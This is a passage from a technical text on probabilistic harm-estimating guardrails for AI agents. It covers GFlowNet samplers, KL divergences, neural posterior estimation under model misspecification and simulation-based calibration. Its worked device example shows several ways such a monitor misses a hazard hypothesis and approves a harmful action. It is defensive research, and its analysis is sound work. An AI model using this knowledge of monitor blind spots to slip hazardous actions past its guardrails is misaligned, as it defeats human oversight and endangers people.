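$$L(\tau) = \left(\ln \frac{Z_\theta\, P_F(\tau)}{R(H)\, P_B(\tau \mid H)}\right)^2.$$

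$P_F(\tau)$ is the product of the network's probabilities for the choices along the trajectory. Sometimes several trajectories lead to the same hypothesis, such as a causal graph whose arrows can be added in any order. $P_B(\tau \mid H)$ divides the hypothesis's score among those trajectories, in shares that add up to 1. In the device example, each hypothesis has only one trajectory, so $P_B = 1$.

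If the loss is zero on every possible trajectory, then $Z_\theta P_F(\tau) = R(H) P_B(\tau \mid H)$ for each one. Summing this equation over the trajectories that lead to $H$ gives $Z_\theta Q(H) = R(H)$, where $Q(H)$ is the network's probability of producing $H$. Summing over all hypotheses then gives $Z_\theta = \sum_H R(H) = Z$, so $Q$ is the exact posterior.

Each training step draws a batch of trajectories, calculates their losses, and adjusts the network and $Z_\theta$ to reduce the average loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Training is on-policy if the trajectories come from the network being trained.

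### How the loss can fall while the sampler gets worse

The argument above needs zero loss on every trajectory, but on-policy training measures the loss only on the trajectories that the network draws. In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that if the average loss on those trajectories is zero, then under a mild condition on $P_B$, the scores implied by the network are correct for every hypothesis that it can produce and zero for all the others.

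A network that produces only A can therefore reach a loss of zero by setting $Z_\theta$ to A's score, which is about 0.59 of the true $Z$. The developers cannot tell that this value is too low, because they do not know the true $Z$.

Neural networks usually give every option at least a tiny probability, so the network's probability of producing C stays above zero. The table shows what happens in case two as this probability shrinks. It uses the best value of $Z_\theta$ for each network and leaves out B, whose posterior probability is about one in ten million.

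| Probability of producing C | Harm estimate | Average loss on own draws | $Z_\theta$ as a share of $Z$ | Draws for a 95% chance of one C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (exact) | 0.37 | 0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | 0.043 | 0.60 | 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.00018 | 0.59 | 3 million |

The loss rises when the network begins to undersample C, but falls back towards zero as C disappears from the samples, so a developer who watched only the loss would think training was going well. In the third row, the harm estimate is already just below the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail lets the device run.

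In the last row, the loss on C is about 180, but C turns up only once in a million draws, so it adds just 0.00018 to the average loss. With batches of 1,024 trajectories, about one batch in 1,000 would contain C, and the others would give the network almost no error to correct. As Dall'Antonia and colleagues explain, once a network fits the hypotheses that are easy to reach, the remaining training signal is proportional to how often it visits the hard ones. Early successes make this worse, because the network shifts its probability towards hypotheses it has already found to score well.

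### Too rare for the sampling budget

The network's probability for C is never exactly zero, so "missed" has to mean that a hypothesis is unlikely to appear in as many draws as the developers can run. If the sampler produces a hypothesis with probability $p$, which can be far below the hypothesis's posterior probability, it needs about $3/p$ independent draws for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A guardrail that makes 1,000 draws will probably miss any hypothesis that its sampler produces much less often than once in 1,000 draws.

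*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, similarly defines a hypothesis as reachable if the network produces it with at least some chosen probability. The number of samples needed to reach the others grows exponentially with the number of improbable choices on the way. Two choices with probability 0.001 each could reduce C's probability to one in a million, and a hypothesis that needed six such choices would have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Larger batches help little, because the extra trajectories come from the same network and mostly repeat what it has already found.

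*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) shows how slow the search can be in a very simple setting. The sampler moves along a row of 100 positions and either stops or advances at each one. Stopping at either end scores 101, and stopping anywhere else scores 1. A correct sampler stops at the first position in 34% of its draws. A sampler that had learned everything except the far end would stop there in 51%, because it would divide the probability among only the positions it had found.

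An untrained network that advances half the time would reach the far end about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. On-policy training reached it after about 190,000 trajectories, presumably because the small scores along the way trained the network to keep advancing. Training still had not converged after 200,000 trajectories. The sampler would lack that guidance for a hazard hypothesis whose partial versions all score close to zero.

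### Reverse and forward KL divergence

Samplers based on variational Bayes can lose hypotheses for the same reason. They usually minimize the reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_H Q(H) \ln \frac{Q(H)}{P(H \mid D)},$$

which averages over the sampler's own draws. Suppose the sampler drops hypotheses with a total posterior probability of $\varepsilon$ but keeps the rest in the right proportions. Each hypothesis that it keeps then has $Q/P = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so the divergence is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$.

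Dropping 1% of the posterior therefore adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence. If that 1% predicts harm with probability 0.9 and the rest predicts it with probability 0.001, the harm estimate falls tenfold, from 0.010 to 0.001. Dropping 2% would add 0.02 nats and lower the estimate from 0.019 to 0.001, so the guardrail would approve an action that it should have stopped. The divergence does not depend on predicted harm, so dropping a dangerous hypothesis increases it by the same amount as dropping a harmless one with the same posterior probability.

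GFlowNets closely resemble variational samplers. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* that on-policy trajectory balance has the same average gradient as the reverse KL divergence, up to a constant factor. The best $\ln Z_\theta$ is also lower than $\ln Z$ by exactly the reverse divergence. In case two, a network that produces only A has a reverse divergence of 0.52 nats, and $e^{-0.52}$ is the 0.59 found above.

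The forward KL divergence averages over the posterior instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_H P(H \mid D) \ln \frac{P(H \mid D)}{Q(H)}.$$

If the sampler produces C with probability one in a million, the forward divergence is 4.9 nats. At one in a billion it is 7.7 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The reverse divergence is 0.52 nats in both cases. But calculating the forward divergence requires draws from the posterior, which the developers wanted the sampler to provide.

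Researchers can measure how much of the target a sampler misses on test problems they have built themselves. Choi and colleagues trained samplers on a mixture of 40 bell-shaped components in two dimensions. They reported a lower bound on the logarithm of the normalizing constant, which is below the true value by the reverse divergence, and an upper bound, which is above it by the forward divergence. Both divergences compare whole trajectories. On-policy trajectory balance gave a lower bound of −2.29 and an upper bound of 273. Adding one of their remedies, a weighted store of earlier draws, changed these to −2.37 and 0.88. The sampler went from missing much of the target to covering it well, but the lower bound, which is calculated from the sampler's own draws, became slightly worse.

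### When the network cannot represent the posterior

Some samplers would lose hypotheses even if they explored everything. In *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou study networks that cannot tell certain partial objects or choices apart. In one example, the network has to add one of two arrows to a graph. A common type of graph network cannot tell the two arrows apart, so it has to give them the same probability even if their scores differ.

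Suppose the network cannot distinguish B from C at the second step and so must produce them equally often. Each draw of B incurs a heavy penalty because B's posterior probability is very low. The network that minimizes the reverse KL divergence therefore almost never takes the "hazard" option, and it produces C in only about 0.03% of its draws. The harm estimate is then about 0.0015, so the guardrail lets the device run. More exploration would not help, because the network would still be unable to distinguish B from C.

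Da Silva and colleagues add a memory of earlier choices to the network, which can help it distinguish objects that look the same but arose in different ways. In the graph example, the network with memory fits any split between the two outcomes. They also prove that memory lets samplers with the simple linear policies they study learn a wider range of distributions.

### Giving one sampler better trajectories

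With trajectory balance, the network can also learn from trajectories it did not draw itself, which is called off-policy training. The perfect solution is the same for any source that can produce every trajectory. The simplest off-policy method is to make some choices at random. If the network flipped a fair coin at 10% of its choices, C would appear at least once in 400 draws on average, and an ordinary batch would contain two or three examples. But a hypothesis that needed 20 neglected choices would still have a probability of about $10^{-26}$. Malek and colleagues found standard random exploration insufficient even for their row of 100 positions.

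A replay buffer stores earlier trajectories for reuse in training. This makes a network less likely to lose a rare hypothesis once it has been sampled, but the buffer contains only what some sampler has already drawn. Choi and colleagues compared several buffers on a five-dimensional version of the 40-component target. On-policy training gave an upper bound of 3,157, and a buffer that chose trajectories uniformly did not improve on it, at 3,267. Favouring trajectories with high scores lowered the bound to 2,413, and favouring those with high losses lowered it to 2,488.

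Choi and colleagues' own buffer lowered it to 1,183. The buffer weights each draw by its score divided by the sampler's probability of producing it. In case two, a single C among a million draws would get about 41% of the total weight, which is its correct share. In a buffer of only 1,000 draws, one C would get nearly all the weight, so Choi and colleagues flatten the weights when a few draws dominate.

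They add sequential Monte Carlo to find new hypotheses. This method builds many candidates in parallel and uses learned scores to compare them at intermediate stages. It can then copy promising candidates and discard poor ones, so it may follow a path that the network alone would rarely take. In five dimensions, sequential Monte Carlo and the weighted buffer together reduced the upper bound to 2.3. The gain was much smaller in a 50-dimensional version where the samplers could also use the slope of the target, with the distance between the samples and the target falling from 3,904 to 3,579.

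This method relies on high intermediate scores to reach a new mode. In case two, the intermediate score of the option "hazard" should equal the sum of B's and C's scores. If training has produced only B from that option, the learned score will be close to B's alone, and the method will tend to discard candidates that lead to C.

Malek and colleagues use the network's mistakes as the signal. They train an auxiliary GFlowNet whose score for a trajectory is

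$$R_{\text{aux}} = R + \lambda L,$$

where $L$ is the main network's loss on that trajectory and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The main network then learns from a mixture of its own trajectories and the auxiliary's. For the device, the main network's loss is near zero on A and about 180 on C, so an auxiliary that came across C would soon return to it. The main network would see many examples of C, its loss there would fall, and the auxiliary would move on.

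The auxiliary still has to draw something in the neglected region before it can measure a loss there. But neural networks generalize, so learning that one trajectory has a high loss can lead the auxiliary to similar ones. Malek and colleagues argue that this makes loss a better guide than novelty, since a network may already handle many hypotheses it has never seen.

The test used bit strings that represent balanced brackets. The sampler should find complete, valid strings, which have high scores. In 16,000 draws at length 48, on-policy training found 54 distinct valid strings, training with an auxiliary rewarded for novelty found 35, and the loss-guided method found 7,553. At length 24, however, on-policy training found 15,309 and the loss-guided method found 7,770.

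An earlier method, Adaptive Teachers, also uses the loss but gives extra weight to trajectories whose scores the main network underestimates, which is the kind of error a missed hypothesis produces. Malek and colleagues compared the methods on three grids. The simpler loss-guided method had slightly lower errors, but the differences were within the spread between runs.

### Training several samplers

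Boosted GFlowNets train networks one after another, each on the part of the score that the earlier ones have not covered. In case two, the first network covers A, so the remaining score is zero for A and almost all of $R(C)$ for C. The second network would learn to produce C, with a constant $Z_\theta$ of about $0.41Z$. Choosing between the two networks in proportion to their constants, 0.59 to 0.41, would recover the exact posterior.

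Removing A's score removes the competition that drew the first network away from C, but the second network still has to find C. If it started by making each choice with equal probability, it would draw C a quarter of the time. In a large space, it could still fail to reach the remaining modes.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested the method on a 31-by-31 grid with three different score patterns. Without added noise, a second network reduced the error by about 85% on a pattern of rings and 81% on one of crescents. On a pattern of eight separate peaks, it reduced the error by only 11%, and adding a third network raised the reduction to 28%. They also proved that if the earlier networks already match the target exactly, adding another cannot make the result worse, because the best value of its constant is zero.

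The mixture method of Younis and colleagues trains its networks at the same time. A classifier divides each hypothesis's score among them, so that network $k$ aims at

$$R_k(H) = R(H)\, f_k(H), \qquad \sum_k f_k(H) = 1.$$

If every network reaches its target and the system picks network $k$ with probability $Z_k/Z$, the probability of producing $H$ is

$$\sum_k \frac{Z_k}{Z} \cdot \frac{R(H) f_k(H)}{Z_k} = \frac{R(H)}{Z},$$

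which is the exact posterior. The classifier learns to credit each hypothesis to the network that produces it most. If one network mostly produces A, the classifier reduces A's score for the others and so encourages them to look elsewhere. In a second version of the method, networks also exchange trajectories, so each one gets examples from its own region even if another network found them.

In a plant-breeding task with 1,024 optimal genotypes, a mixture of 64 networks that exchanged trajectories found 39% of the optima. Independent networks found 31%, and 64 copies that pooled their updates found 20%. Without the exchange, the mixture did no better than independent networks. Each method used 262 million trajectories in total.

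The task has 20 sites with two possible values each, so there are only about a million genotypes. The same budget would have been enough to check every genotype 250 times, yet the best method still missed more than 600 optima. Part of the reason may be that the optima have different scores, so even a correct sampler would produce some of them rarely. The share of optima found therefore doesn't measure how much of the probability was covered. Optima also count as found if they appeared at any time during training, even if the finished samplers no longer produce them.

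On five of six patterns in a ten-dimensional grid, the mixture generally found more modes than independent or pooled networks when many networks shared the budget. The sixth pattern had 1,023 isolated spikes and nothing to guide the sampler towards them, so it is the closest to an isolated hazard hypothesis. No method benefited from more networks there. Younis and colleagues explain that the difficulty is reaching any spike at all, which dividing up the space does not make easier. Only an evolutionary method found every spike, with up to eight networks. It randomly alters the weights of a population of networks and passes their best trajectories to a single learner.

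The mixture's advantage also depends on the loss. When Younis and colleagues repeated a test with a loss that also checks parts of trajectories, the results of all four methods with 64 networks were within 7% of one another.

### Known and unknown modes

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the modes beforehand. They had placed the 40 components and the grid patterns themselves, and they had a rule for identifying valid bracket strings and optimal genotypes. They did not give the samplers the locations of the modes, but they could count the modes the samplers missed. Developers of a harm estimator could not do this, because they would need a complete list of the important hypotheses, and if they had one, the sampler would have little left to find.

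The peptide experiment by Dall'Antonia and colleagues is closer to that situation. A GFlowNet designed chains of up to ten amino acids, and another model predicted whether they would kill microbes. Nobody had listed all the good chains, so the researchers could count the ones the samplers found but not the ones they missed. At the highest noise setting, a single network found about 5,000 on average. A boosted pair found about 60,000 when the second network aimed directly at the part of the score that the first had not covered. A pair trained with another form of the loss, in which the two networks together aim at the whole score, found only 163. The paper claims that boosting has an advantage in every condition, but its own results contradict this.

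Malek and colleagues also tried a task closer to the harm estimator's. The hypotheses were causal graphs with 5 to 13 variables, each scored by how well it explained simulated data. The researchers measured how well the samplers' probabilities for individual arrows separated real arrows from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 13 variables, there are about $2 \times 10^{31}$ possible graphs. At that size, the loss-guided method scored 0.57, on-policy training 0.56 and the novelty method 0.55.

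The paper reports a clear advantage for its method from nine variables upwards, but most of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, and there were only three runs. The test also compares the samplers with the true graph, not with the posterior. With limited data, even the exact posterior could score poorly on this test, so the results don't show how many credible graphs the samplers missed. Calibration tests, which use simulated data to check a sampler, are a more direct way to find out.

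### If the prior is zero

None of the remedies above changes the scores, so they cannot recover C in case one, where its score is zero. Trajectory balance takes the logarithm of the score, so a draw of C would give an infinite loss. Programmers have to exclude such draws or replace the zero with a tiny positive number.

If a tiny number replaced the zero, the loss-guided auxiliary might sample C more often at first, because the main network's loss there would be large. But those examples would train the main network to produce C less often. Sequential Monte Carlo would give C a final weight of practically zero. A boosted network would have no uncovered score to fit at C, and a mixture would divide a score of practically zero among its networks.

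## When a wrong model also makes the sampler wrong

A hypothesis missing from the prior can also make the sampler wrong if it is a common type of learned sampler that developers train on data simulated from their model. If the model lacks the true hypothesis, the real data may be unlike any of the training data, and the sampler's output may then differ even from the wrong model's posterior.

### Training on simulated data

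The most common method is neural posterior estimation. The developers draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate a dataset from it, and train a network to give that hypothesis a high probability when it sees the dataset. Over many simulations, the network $q$ minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{H \sim P(H),\; D \sim P(D \mid H)}\left[\ln q(H \mid D)\right].$$

This objective equals the forward KL divergence averaged over simulated datasets, up to a constant. Simulation provides the posterior draws that a GFlowNet's developers lack, because the hypothesis that generated a dataset is a draw from the posterior given that dataset. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, minimizing the objective gives the exact posterior for every dataset the model can produce.

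The loss gives no weight to datasets that the model never produces. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "simulation gap" for a critical difference between the model that generated the training data and the process that generates the real data.

Such a gap could arise with the device. Suppose the class contains only A and B, and the developers simulate a million datasets of 1,000 readings each. Datasets from A almost never have more than about 260 anomalies, and datasets from B almost never have fewer than about 530. The exact posterior switches from A to B at 387 anomalies, but a network could switch anywhere between 260 and 530 with practically no effect on its training loss. The real device produces 300 anomalies. A network that switched at 400 would return A and estimate the probability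 of harm at 0.001, in agreement with the exact posterior, while one that switched at 290 would return B and estimate it at 0.5.

A network given only the count might well switch near the middle of the gap, close to the right place. There is less reason to expect this with more complicated data. The gap also depends on the amount of data. With 100 readings, A produces 30 or more anomalies in about 1% of its datasets, so the training data would include more than 5,000 such examples and the network would learn to attribute them to A.

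Schmitt and colleagues warn that a poor prior can cause similar trouble even when the true hypothesis is in the class. If C had a prior of one in a million, a million simulations would include about one dataset from C. After 1,000 real readings, exact inference would still assign C a probability near 1, but the network would have had almost no examples of C to learn from.

### Samplers that use the real data

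Markov chain Monte Carlo has no simulation gap, because it calculates prior times likelihood for the real data at every step. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, explains that a converged Markov chain returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. This posterior concentrates on the KL-closest estimate, which *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes as "wrong-yet-interpretable". When there is a simulation gap, a network may instead return something that is not the posterior of any coherent model.

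A GFlowNet trained on the score for one fixed dataset has no simulation gap either. It can still miss hypotheses, but its scores come from the real readings, so unusual readings do not take it outside its training data. In case one, it would learn to return A whether the device had produced 200 anomalies or 300. The problem returns if developers want one network to handle many datasets, because the network must then take the dataset as an input, and a new dataset may be unlike those used in training.

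### How trained networks behave on unfamiliar data

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, ran the first benchmark of these networks on misspecified models. In their simplest example, the network estimates the mean of a normal distribution from the average and standard deviation of 100 observations. The model fixes the standard deviation of the observations at 1, but Cannon and colleagues added noise that raised it to about 2.2 at the second noise level.

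The standard deviation carries no information about the mean in this model, so the exact posterior does not depend on it. The networks had learned from simulations in which the standard deviation was always close to 1, and 2.2 is about 17 standard deviations outside that range. Three types of network, which had all been accurate without the added noise, became badly wrong in different ways, and two of them returned posteriors that did not overlap. Retraining from different random starting points always led to a similar decline in accuracy, but nobody could predict the direction of a particular network's error and so correct for it in advance.

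The full benchmark used three models, each with 50 datasets at five levels of misspecification, and compared the networks with reference posteriors. As misspecification increased, individual networks generally became more overconfident and varied more. Averaging several networks helped in most settings but did not always prevent failure. A much simpler method, which keeps the 1% of 100,000 simulations closest to the real data, performed well on two models. On the third, a model of financial volatility with a sudden turbulent period, no method was satisfactory at every level.

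Schmitt and colleagues measured the sampler error in a psychological model of how people make quick decisions. They simulated 100 datasets of reaction times from the model, then made further sets in which 10% of the responses were very fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of both. For each dataset, they compared the network's posterior with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo. Both methods used the same model, which did not account for the contamination, so the distance between the two posteriors measures only the sampler error.

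| Data | Median distance between the network's posterior and the MCMC posterior |
|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 |

Inference can fail in this way even on data that are possible under the model. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, trained a network to estimate ten means, each with a normal prior centred on 0 with variance 1. The network failed completely once the observations were around 2, and its posterior shrank to almost a single point. About 3% of observations simulated from their model would lie at least that far from 0.

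### Detecting unfamiliar data

Many of these samplers have two parts. A summary network compresses the dataset into a few numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. They then measure how far the summaries of real data are from the simulated ones, and flag the real data if the distance is larger than simulated data would usually produce. The method needs no examples of misspecified data. In the reaction-time experiment, this distance rose and fell with the posterior error, from 0.45 without contamination to 2.68 with fast guesses.

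The alarm can only respond to information that the summaries keep. In a test with two unknown means, a network with two summaries did not detect observations with the wrong variance or foreign noise. Its posterior was not much affected either, because that posterior depends only on the two averages. A network with four summaries detected both problems, but its posterior also became less accurate. The first network's result would give a harm estimator's developers little reassurance, because a feature that does not affect the posterior over known hypotheses may still be the only sign of an unknown hazard.

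Unfamiliar data can also have summaries that look typical. Suppose the device's summary network turns 1,000 readings into one number, preserves the order of the anomaly counts, and spreads the simulated datasets over a normal distribution centred on 0. Datasets from A would fill the negative half and those from B the positive half. The real count of 300 lies between them, so its summary would be near 0, the most typical value. A check on one such device would therefore miss the problem, but a check on a batch of 20 should detect it, because all 20 summaries would be close to 0 instead of spread out.

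The test also worked better with more datasets in a model of the spread of COVID-19. With five time series, it almost always detected data from three altered versions of the model. With one series, it detected data from a version without a "carrier" stage only 63% of the time. Schmitt and colleagues applied the test to Germany's reported cases from March and April 2020. It found no sign of misspecification, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because a test that fails to detect a missing stage more than a third of the time cannot show that a model is right.

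### Repairs that recover the wrong model's posterior

Some repairs correct the network's output to match the exact posterior of the model it was trained on. The most direct is to run Markov chain Monte Carlo on the flagged datasets. Running it on every dataset would often be too slow. Schmitt and colleagues mention a project with more than a million datasets, where this would have taken years.

When the likelihood is available, importance reweighting takes less computation. It gives each draw a weight equal to prior times likelihood, divided by the network's probability of producing that draw. Suppose the network returned A and B equally often for the device with 300 anomalies. The readings favour A by 156 nats, so A would receive nearly all the weight and the estimate would be 0.001. If the network returned only B, there would be no draws of A to reweight, and the estimate would stay at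 0.5.

Mishra and colleagues change the training instead. Bayes' rule implies that

$$P(D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(H \mid D)}$$

for every hypothesis $H$ with posterior probability. The left side does not depend on $H$, so the right side has to be the same for all of them. If the network's $q(H \mid D)$ replaces the posterior and the ratio varies, the network is wrong. Their self-consistency loss is the variance of the ratio's logarithm,

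$$\mathrm{Var}_{H}\left[\ln P(D \mid H) + \ln P(H) - \ln q(H \mid D)\right].$$

For the network that splits its probability evenly between A and B, the variance is about 6,000. The calculation needs a dataset but not its true explanation, so developers can train on real data whose causes they do not know. In the experiment with ten means, which used only artificial data, Mishra and colleagues added 32 observations centred on 3 without giving the network the true means. The network then stayed close to the exact posterior, even for observations further out than any in its training data.

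They prove that, with a known likelihood, the loss reaches its minimum only at the exact posterior, whatever process generated the real data. The method is therefore safe to add to ordinary training, but it cannot correct the model. If the network must also learn the likelihood, the proof no longer holds. A network could then reach zero loss by returning the prior for every dataset and treating all data as equally likely under every hypothesis.

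The loss can also fail to detect missed hypotheses when the variance is calculated over draws from the network itself, as in Mishra and colleagues' experiments. A network that returns only B has zero variance on its own draws, just as a GFlowNet that produces only A has zero loss under on-policy trajectory balance. The method also allows hypotheses to be drawn from the prior, which would expose the error for the device because half the draws would be A.

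Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, applied self-consistency training to networks that compare models, a task close to the harm estimator's. In two synthetic and two real case studies, the training made comparisons more robust when the likelihood was available, even if the models were badly wrong. Estimating each model's parameters first also worked better than training a network to output the models' probabilities directly.

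In case one, a network successfully repaired this way returns 0.001. If the unrepaired network had happened to return B, the guardrail would have stopped the device, and the repair would make the guardrail approve the hazard.

### Repairs that change the model

Other repairs assume that the model may be wrong. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) introduced an explicit error model for the difference between simulated and observed data. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, learn the error model from real observations whose true parameters are unknown. The simplest version of this model adds normally distributed noise to every simulated result, and training sets the amount of noise so that the simulations match the observations as well as possible.

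Suppose the developers have records from many similar devices, each with about 300 anomalies in 1,000 readings. The best-fitting noise would have a standard deviation of about 135 anomalies. The device's count of 300 would then be 0.7 standard deviations from A's expected 200 and 2.2 from B's expected 600. B's posterior probability would rise to about 0.1 and the harm estimate to about 0.05, so the guardrail would stop the device.

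The estimate depends on the error model. If the developers assumed instead that the sensor sometimes reports a normal reading as anomalous, an error rate of one in eight would raise A's anomaly rate to exactly 0.3. A would then fit the readings perfectly, and the estimate would be 0.001 again. The readings are not enough to determine which error model gives the right estimate of harm. O'Callaghan and colleagues assume that the unmodelled error does not change what the parameters mean, and they note that even the best fit within a family of error models does not guarantee that credible intervals have the right coverage.

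Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, use a small set of real observations for which the true parameters are known. They first train a posterior network on plentiful simulations. They then use a technique called flow matching to train a second network on the real examples, so that it learns to move draws from a distribution built with the first network towards the true posterior. The developers don't need to know what is wrong with the model. Some earlier methods assume that real data give no further information about the parameters once the matching simulated data are known, and Ruhlmann and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the simulator leaves out a parameter.

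To use this method in case one, the developers would need to calibrate the prediction of harm itself rather than the choice between A and B, because neither label is correct for a device with hazard C. If they ran 20 similar devices in a contained test and 18 caused harm, a good correction would bring the estimate close to 0.9. They would learn little from those tests about a different hazard with different readings.

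The evidence for most of these robust methods is only experimental. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) claim the first theoretical guarantees of robustness for amortized methods of this kind. They train a network to approximate the likelihood, then update the prior with a different loss that gives extreme observations less weight. In one example, outliers made up 10% of the observations and pulled an ordinary network's posterior far from the correct values, but the new method's posterior stayed centred on those values.

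The guarantees cover outliers such as those from faulty instruments, but they do not help in case one, where each reading is either normal or anomalous and the evidence for C comes from how often anomalies occur. Giving extreme readings less weight could also be dangerous if those readings were the first sign of a new hazard.

The table compares the results for the device in case one after 1,000 readings.

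| Method | Harm estimate |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on simulations | From 0.001 to 0.5, depending on how it generalizes |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, or successful reweighting or self-consistency training | 0.001 |
| Error model with noise added to the count | About 0.05 |
| Error model with false anomalies | 0.001 |
| Calibration on 20 contained tests, 18 of them harmful | About 0.9 |

### Questions unlike the training data

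A guardrail is most useful when an agent proposes something new, which is also when the guardrail's network is most likely to receive unfamiliar data. The experiments above show that a network can pass every check on simulated data and still fail on real data, because simulated data seldom fall in the regions where it fails. Those experiments used small scientific models, so the sizes of their errors do not apply to a harm estimator.

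Schmitt and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by correcting the posterior for that dataset with a slower method. This is reasonable when the aim is to recover the model's posterior, but it could be a mistake for a guardrail, because the alarm may also be evidence that the true hypothesis is missing from the prior. In case one, the slower method would return 0.001, and a guardrail that relied on that number would let the device run. The developers should keep the alarm in force after the correction and hold the action until someone has looked for other explanations. But if they set the alarm to go off for 5% of datasets that the model describes correctly, the guardrail would delay about one in 20 harmless actions even in familiar situations.

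## Tests that tell inference error from model error

When a guardrail approves a hazard or an alarm flags unfamiliar data, developers need to know whether to repair the sampler or the model. They can test the sampler on simulated datasets, because they know which hypothesis produced each one. They can test the model by comparing simulated data with real readings. The first test cannot detect a missing hypothesis, and the second is hard to interpret while the sampler may be faulty.

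### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a general test of a sampler, usually shortened to SBC. It works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\tilde H$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $\tilde D$ from $\tilde H$.
3. Run the sampler on $\tilde D$ to get $M$ draws.
4. Choose a test quantity, such as predicted harm, and count the draws on which it is lower than it is for $\tilde H$. This count is the rank of $\tilde H$, from 0 to $M$.

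The developers repeat these steps many times and check whether every rank comes up about equally often. With only three hypotheses, many draws will tie with $\tilde H$. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) place $\tilde H$ at random among the tied draws.

The ranks are uniform under exact inference because of Bayes' rule. The probability of drawing $\tilde H$ and then simulating $\tilde D$ is

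$$P(\tilde H)\,P(\tilde D \mid \tilde H) = P(\tilde D)\,P(\tilde H \mid \tilde D).$$

Given the dataset, $\tilde H$ is therefore a draw from the exact posterior. If the sampler is exact, its $M$ draws come from the same posterior. All $M+1$ draws are then independent and identically distributed, so $\tilde H$ has a probability of $1/(M+1)$ of landing in each position.

If the ranks are not uniform, the shape of their histogram can suggest the type of error. A sampler whose posteriors are too narrow gives $\tilde H$ extreme ranks too often, producing a U shape. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a bias in one direction produces a slope. Talts and colleagues ran the test on a simple regression with 10,000 simulated datasets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed, while an automatic form of variational Bayes failed badly on the slope of the regression line.

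SBC can catch the faulty sampler in case two. Suppose the sampler weighs A and B correctly but never returns C, and the developers run 1,000 simulations with 99 draws each. About 20 of the simulated datasets come from C. On those, every draw predicts less harm than C does, so C always gets the top rank. The other 980 simulations spread evenly over the 100 ranks. The top rank therefore comes up about 30 times instead of about 10, a difference of more than six standard deviations. With only 9 draws per simulation, it would come up about 118 times instead of 100, which could be chance.

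Kühmichel and colleagues point out that the test usually needs hundreds of simulated datasets, which take a long time to analyze with Markov chains but almost no time with a network that accepts any dataset as input. If the sampler is a GFlowNet trained on the score for one fixed dataset, the developers would have to train a new network for every simulation. The test would then evaluate their training procedure rather than the particular network in the guardrail.

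### Why case one passes

In case one, the prior contains only A and B, so the developers simulate datasets only from A and B. Inference is exact, so the ranks are uniform and the test passes. The test doesn't use the 30 anomalies in the real readings. Talts and colleagues acknowledge that SBC checks the computation and gives no assurance that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

An exception can arise when developers write the simulator separately from the model and the two differ. If the engineers' simulator included hazard C but the estimator's hypothesis class did not, the ranks would be uneven even under exact inference. Talts and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by simulating regression slopes from a prior ten times as wide as the one they fitted, which gave a clear U shape. So SBC can expose a hypothesis missing from the prior only if somebody has put that hypothesis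 in the simulator.

Modrák and colleagues explain that a failed test means the simulator, the model code and the sampler do not all match, but doesn't show which one is wrong, so the sampler may not be at fault. In their example, from a user forum for statistical software, three proposals for the same piece of a model all looked plausible, but SBC revealed that one had an exponent that was off by one. The resulting bias was small enough that an informal look at the results would probably have missed it.

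### Rare hypotheses and cancelling errors

SBC averages over the prior, so it gives little weight to hypotheses with low prior probability. Suppose C had a prior of 0.0001. In 1,000 simulations, there would be a 90% chance that none came from C, in which case the faulty sampler would pass. If one did come from C, it would add one count to a rank that should have about ten anyway. But after 300 anomalies in 1,000 readings from the real device, C's exact posterior probability would be close to 1 even with that prior.

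Adding simulations strengthens the test only slowly. To get evidence as strong as with a prior of 0.02, the developers would need about 200,000 simulations with 20,000 draws each. That is 40,000 times as many draws, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the hypothesis's prior probability.

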